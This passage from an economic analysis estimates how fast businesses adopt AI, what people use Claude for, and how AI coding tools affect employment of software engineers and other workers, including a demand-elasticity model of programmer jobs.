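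The bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes every business will eventually use AI. Some industries may level off much lower, for example because many of their firms are very small and do physical work. If an industry's ceiling is 70%, adoption slows as it approaches 70%, and an industry with a ceiling of 50% never reaches 60%. The table uses the May figures and a rate of 0.5.

| Industry | Share using AI in May 2026 | Years to 60% if the ceiling is 100% | Years to 60% if the ceiling is 70% |
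|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| All businesses | 19.8% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Retail | About 14% | 4.4 | 6.4 |

Early data can't distinguish between the two columns, because the curves look nearly the same until an industry gets close to its ceiling. Software's history is also a poor guide to industries with lower ceilings, because software's own ceiling may be close to 100% if nearly every software company can use AI for its main work.

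Industries may also grow at different rates. The Census Bureau found no significant change in Information or in finance between December and May, when a rate of 0.5 should have added four or five percentage points to each. The survey could easily have missed an increase that size, since the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, puts the standard errors for sectors at about 1 to 3 percentage points.

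Software's lead in AI use appears to be shrinking, but some or all of the change may come from new survey wording. The Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) reports that 13.8% of Information businesses used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 3.8% of all businesses. If the log-odds of adoption rise by 0.5 a year, the average business was then about 2.8 years behind the Information sector. The same calculation gives 2.0 years for May 2026. But the newer question also counts uses like marketing and office work, which probably raised the figure for other industries more than for Information.

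Businesses' own plans may be a better leading indicator than anything in software, because forecasters can check them every six months. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the beginning of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that adoption at the end of June was in line with that. More recently, firms have underestimated their future use. Lichtenberg reports that use is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier, and that 28.2% now expect to be using AI within another six months. If they underestimate by the same amount again, the real figure will be about 30.5%, which implies a rate of 0.55, again close to the rate in the past data.

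In October 2026 the Census Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in its survey question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. Reported use went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the new wording doesn't seem to have confused many people, but two readings are too few to be sure.

### What do people use Claude for?

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks which tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic samples conversations and uses a classifier to match them to the tasks of different occupations. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the index overstates coding's share of AI use in general. The trend in that share is more informative than its level.

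Software development made up 37.2% of the more than four million conversations that Handa, Tamkin and colleagues analyzed for the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, according to an online summary of a later edition, *Anthropic Economic Index Report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026, coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai, the chat website, according to The Decoder. Meanwhile, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of conversations to 19% in three months. The newest edition (Anthropic, 2026) puts the share for computer and mathematical occupations at roughly 30%, although they have only 4% of US jobs.

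These figures suggest that coding's share is falling slowly while other uses grow. They don't show that people are coding less with Claude, because programmers have been moving from the website to Claude Code, and coding's share can fall even as the amount of coding grows, if total use grows faster. The three figures also cover different mixes of Anthropic's products, so the seven-point drop could partly reflect changes in what Anthropic counted.

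The index also tracks whether people delegate work to Claude or collaborate with it. Anthropic calls a conversation automated when Claude does a task with little or no input, as in "translate this document", or when the person only sends back corrections. In the first edition, 43% of use was automated. By September 2025 it was about 50% on Claude.ai and 77% among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, according to Anthropic. The business figure is high partly because programs send requests to Claude without a person taking part.

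The June 2026 edition rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than sessions in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people in Claude Code left more decisions to Claude on the same kind of task. For example, the median person who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. The gap was 0.26 points when both groups used the same model.

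This is some of the best evidence that habits from coding can spread to other work, because the same model handled blog posts, which are not code, differently in a tool built for programmers. But people who write blog posts in Claude Code are unusual. Many are probably engineers who already trust agents, and a marketing department might not adopt single prompts so easily.

Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People in occupations where AI already does a lot, such as software engineering, expected about as much further progress over that year as people in occupations where it does little, such as construction management. If they are right, software's lead won't shrink soon. But only 12% of the respondents were women, 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, and people who chose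 to use Claude probably think better of AI than their colleagues do.

### Are there fewer programmers?

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a paper in which Federal Reserve economists compile the evidence on American software engineers. Software engineering employment kept growing after the release of ChatGPT, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than the estimated rate without AI. If that gap lasted three years, employment would end up about 9% below its estimated level without AI. With about 1.7 million software engineering jobs in the country, that would be roughly 160,000 jobs that companies never created.

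That loss is significant but far smaller than the change in coding. If AI had doubled what each engineer produces and companies wanted no more software than before, they would need half as many engineers. Either the typical engineer's output has risen much less than that or companies are buying more software, and probably both are true. The method also leaves out self-employed people. Some of the missing employees may be running their own businesses, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the job market is healthier than the estimate implies.

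Young workers seem to have fared worse. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of Americans, to compare employment from late 2022 onward in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, including software development, fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The estimate compares workers within the same company, so companies shrinking overall can't explain the decline.

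Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, reports that an August 2026 study from the same Stanford group put employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19% below its expected level. If the two figures are comparable, the gap has widened by about half in a year.

The strongest objection is that the decline began in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared and was not good enough to replace a junior developer. Interest rates were rising quickly then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. Comparing workers within a company doesn't remove this problem if companies respond to high interest rates by hiring fewer beginners everywhere. In 2025 Stinebrickner-Kauffman heard from a coding bootcamp that the market for engineers was just as weak in industries such as finance that banned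 staff from using AI tools. But a pandemic correction should have faded by 2026, and the gap grew instead.

Companies' expectations about AI could reconcile these points. One engineering manager told Stinebrickner-Kauffman that AI wasn't yet making the team more productive, but executives expected it to do the work of entry-level staff within a year. A junior engineer is a long-term investment, so a company that expects this has little reason to train one. Hiring could therefore fall before AI can do the work.

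The decline in young engineers found in the payroll studies also can't explain the whole 9% gap. If people under 26 were a tenth of all software engineers, losing a fifth of them would reduce the total by only 2%. Unless the Federal Reserve estimate is too high, companies must be hiring fewer experienced engineers too.

Anthropic is an extreme case. Between early 2025 and 2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company tripled in size over the same period, so if its technical staff grew at the same rate, the number of junior technical staff about doubled. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's report on AI and hiring, which it published ahead of an expected stock-market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on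 AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026).

Other companies describe milder effects. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 businesses that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring.

### Are other occupations losing jobs?

Few businesses say that AI has changed how many people they employ. In a Census question asked from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their employment in the past six months, 2.0% said it had decreased it, and 95.7% reported no change (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). The answers were nearly the same two years earlier, even though far fewer businesses used AI then. Information was the only sector in which more than 8% of businesses reported a change.

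These answers give a corner shop the same weight as a bank, and they leave out jobs that companies would have created but didn't. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting to it were more likely to report cutting jobs. If most firms are still at an early stage, today's average may understate the effect on jobs as they adopt AI more fully.

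Goldman Sachs looks at industries instead of individual firms. Its economists see job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment, a statistically significant relationship. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. That would be about 130,000 a year, less than 0.1% of American employment. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that an October memo from the bank described effects spreading from technology to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

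That looks like other work following software, with two qualifications. The technology industry also overhired during the pandemic, so its high AI use and weak job growth may not be connected. The job losses have also been narrow. Output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026).

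Layoff announcements are a much worse measure. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 such layoffs in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people can't have changed that much in five months, so the count must depend mostly on how companies explain their cuts.

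Narayanan and Kapoor call it "AI washing" when companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The payments company Block blamed AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than a shortage of money. New York State asks companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI is a cause. In the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none ticked it. Nespresso later ticked it for 46 workers, out of roughly 25,000 covered by the notices.

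A company might leave the box unchecked to stay out of the news, so zero is probably too low. In a survey of over 1,000 executives around the world, some 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, while 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already put to use. Automated coding may therefore be leading to job losses in other occupations by changing what executives expect, before the models can do the work. Some of these companies may have to hire again.

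Job losses could also come all at once, because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, Goldman's forecast that AI could eventually displace about 9% of workers couldn't be checked against the data until the next recession. That may come soon, since American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that among people who have lost AI-exposed jobs, those aged 35 and over have been hurt most. Although a slowdown in hiring mostly hurts the young, a wave of layoffs would probably hurt older workers more.

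### Deciding, executing and delivering

AI has automated a lot of coding, but few programmers have lost their jobs as a result. Narayanan and Kapoor's description of software work suggests why. Engineers decide what to build, execute it by designing and writing the code, and deliver it by testing, integrating and maintaining it. AI has compressed the execution stage and left the other two mostly alone.

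Coding was only part of a developer's job even before AI agents. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 paper whose review of earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. They also point to the GitHub study, in which a huge increase in code led to few additional releases. Supervising agents also takes effort. In the SWE-chat records of open-source developers, people kept only 44% of the code that agents wrote when they saved changes to their projects. They asked for help understanding existing code (19% of requests) more often than for new code (13%).

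The argument has a precedent within the industry. For more than two decades, the Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted programmers, who mostly carry out assigned work, separately from software engineers, who also decide what to build and deliver it. The number of programming jobs has been shrinking, and they pay much less than software engineering jobs. On this view, AI is accelerating a trend that had already begun.

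Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models won't remove people's role in deciding what to build and delivering it. Deciding what to build means weighing what users need, what competitors are doing and what regulators allow. Once a company can leave a decision to AI, so can its competitors, and people move on to harder decisions that still give an advantage. Delivery needs someone to answer for the result. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting.

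A skeptic can accept most of this and still expect far fewer engineers. Agents have already taken over some decisions that engineers used to make, such as how to structure a program, and they write many of the tests. Even if engineers move up to harder decisions, a company may need fewer people to make them. For example, a team might have ten engineers who decide how to build features and one person who decides which features to build. If AI decides how to build them, choosing the features may become more valuable but still take only one person.

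Accountability may not require many people either. Engineers review AI's code closely because it is unreliable. If a future model made fewer mistakes than a reviewer misses, reading every line wouldn't be worth the time. Someone would still be responsible for the code, but a person can be responsible for work they haven't inspected, as a chief executive is for the company's accounts. The law may require a human signature, but it doesn't limit how much work one person can sign for.

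The evidence so far is mixed. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led far more of the company's research in August than in February, so AI is moving quickly toward the ends of the sandwich there. But METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed for them, and OpenAI's agents often needed a person to step in on longer tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who published in June, before the latest models, would probably reply that society can choose to keep people in charge through laws and professional norms. That argument is weaker for software than for medicine, because software has few such laws and the choice falls mostly to companies under pressure to cut costs.

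Researchers could settle the disagreement by tracking how much finished software a company ships for each hour people spend deciding and checking. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, that ratio should level off as models improve. A steady rise would support the skeptic, particularly if companies also began hiring fewer senior engineers.

### When does cheaper software mean more programmers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software engineers might even rise, because people buy much more software when it gets cheaper. Whether it rises depends on the price elasticity of demand for software, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. Halving the price doubles the amount people buy if ε is 1 and quadruples it if ε is 2.

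Suppose AI makes each programmer u times as productive, and programmers' pay is the whole cost of software. The price falls to 1/u of what it was, buyers want u^ε times as much, and each programmer makes u times as much, so the number of programmers changes by a factor of

u^(ε − 1).

Employment rises if ε is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. But software also has costs that AI may not reduce, such as sales, servers and customer support. If these are half of the total, doubling programmers' productivity lowers the price by only a quarter, so demand grows less. The table shows how many programmers companies need after AI doubles programmers' productivity, compared with before.

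| ε | Programmers' pay is the whole cost | Programmers' pay is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 2.5 | 2.83 | 1.03 |

In the second case, employment rises only if ε is above about 2.4. So cheaper code doesn't guarantee more programming jobs, even when buyers respond strongly to the lower price.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for high demand is that American programmer employment grew from almost nothing around 1950 to millions while programming tools kept improving. But incomes also rose over that period and computers became vastly cheaper, so people would have wanted more software even if its price hadn't changed. Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of business income has fallen since 2000 as computers got cheaper, which is evidence against high demand.

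The Federal Reserve estimate suggests that demand hasn't yet caught up with productivity. If AI doubled productivity and left employment 9% lower than it would have been, ε is about 0.9 when pay is the whole cost and about 2.1 when pay is half the cost. Both values are too low to raise employment in their respective cases. Demand usually takes time to respond, since somebody has to think of the new software and persuade customers to buy it, so ε could be higher over ten years than over three.

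The calculation also assumes that people remain necessary. If AI also did the deciding and checking, a boom in software would increase the use of AI agents, and engineering jobs would not recover at any value of ε. New software might also come from people who aren't engineers. One person who had left engineering a decade earlier told Stinebrickner-Kauffman that they routinely built tools with AI that would otherwise never have existed. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this won't become the norm, because people expected the same of the early languages FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, and it never happened.

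Narayanan and Kapoor claim that most other professions are "even more cushioned" than software because they are more heavily regulated. That is plausible for doctors, auditors and lawyers. But growing demand can also protect jobs, and software may have more room for it than most professions. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the collapse of farm employment to the limit on how much people can eat, and some office work could face a similar limit. A household needs one tax return a year however cheap it gets, and cheaper customer service doesn't give people more problems to report.

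The occupations most at risk would then be those where anyone may do the work and customers don't want much more of it. Customer service fits that description well, and Goldman already sees job losses there. It could lose a larger share of its jobs than programming does, even if AI takes longer to learn the work.
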